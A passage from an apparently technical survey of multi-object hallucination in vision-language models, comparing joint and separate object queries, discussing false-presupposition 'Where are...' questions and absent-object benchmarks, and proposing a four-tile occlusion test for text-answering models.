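Asking about several objects at once does not always make a model less accurate. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew boxes around five objects and asked models to choose a class for each from a list of 50. When all five belonged to different classes, LLaVA-13B was right 12.6% of the time when asked about them together and 23.9% when asked about them one at a time. GPT-4o did better when asked about them together, at 66.0% against 54.3%. These figures are for images from the datasets' training portions. They do not support the paper's general conclusion that models hallucinate more when dealing with several objects.

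LLaVA-34B scored 85.8% when all five objects were of the same class and 18.9% when all were different, so a model can do well on some joint questions by repeating one answer. A question about a cat, an apple and a butterfly avoids this shortcut because the objects are all different. But the boxes in the five-object test show the model where to look, whereas the three-object question gives the names and asks for the locations.

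A question that begins "Where are..." also assumes that everything it names is in the picture. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes such questions from those that ask whether an object is present, as in the older POPE benchmark. "Where are..." questions are harder when an object is missing, since the model has to detect the false assumption without being asked to check it. Some newer tests remove an object from a photograph but leave the rest of the scene, which still suggests that the object should be there.

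*GroundingME*, a related test from the end of 2025, asked models to locate objects from descriptions, some of which contained a subtle error that should have made the model refuse. Most models scored 0% on those descriptions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B with examples of wrong descriptions raised its score from 0% to 27.9%. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) still describes absent objects as a central unsolved problem, and points out that ordinary localisation tests assume the target exists. There are now tests in which a description can match several objects or none, but a list with two present objects and one absent one is a different case, in which the right answer would locate the cat and the apple and say that there is no butterfly.

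### A four-tile test for generated answers

No one appears to have published a version of the four-tile test for models that answer in text. Cui and colleagues come closest with their three-object pictures, but they test answers and internal changes rather than relevance maps. Most studies of internal mechanisms use open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest current models.

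Such a test would be easy to build. The tester could ask the model where the three objects are, keep its answer fixed, and blur one tile at a time. Measuring how much each blur lowers the log probability of each location phrase would give a table with a row for each object and a column for each tile, which could be scored in the same way as the dual-encoder maps. Changing the order of the names would show how much the later phrases depend on the earlier ones, and asking about each object separately would remove that dependence.

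The answers and the maps would need separate scores. If the model's answer wrongly places the butterfly in the cat's tile, a faithful map for that phrase may well highlight the cat.
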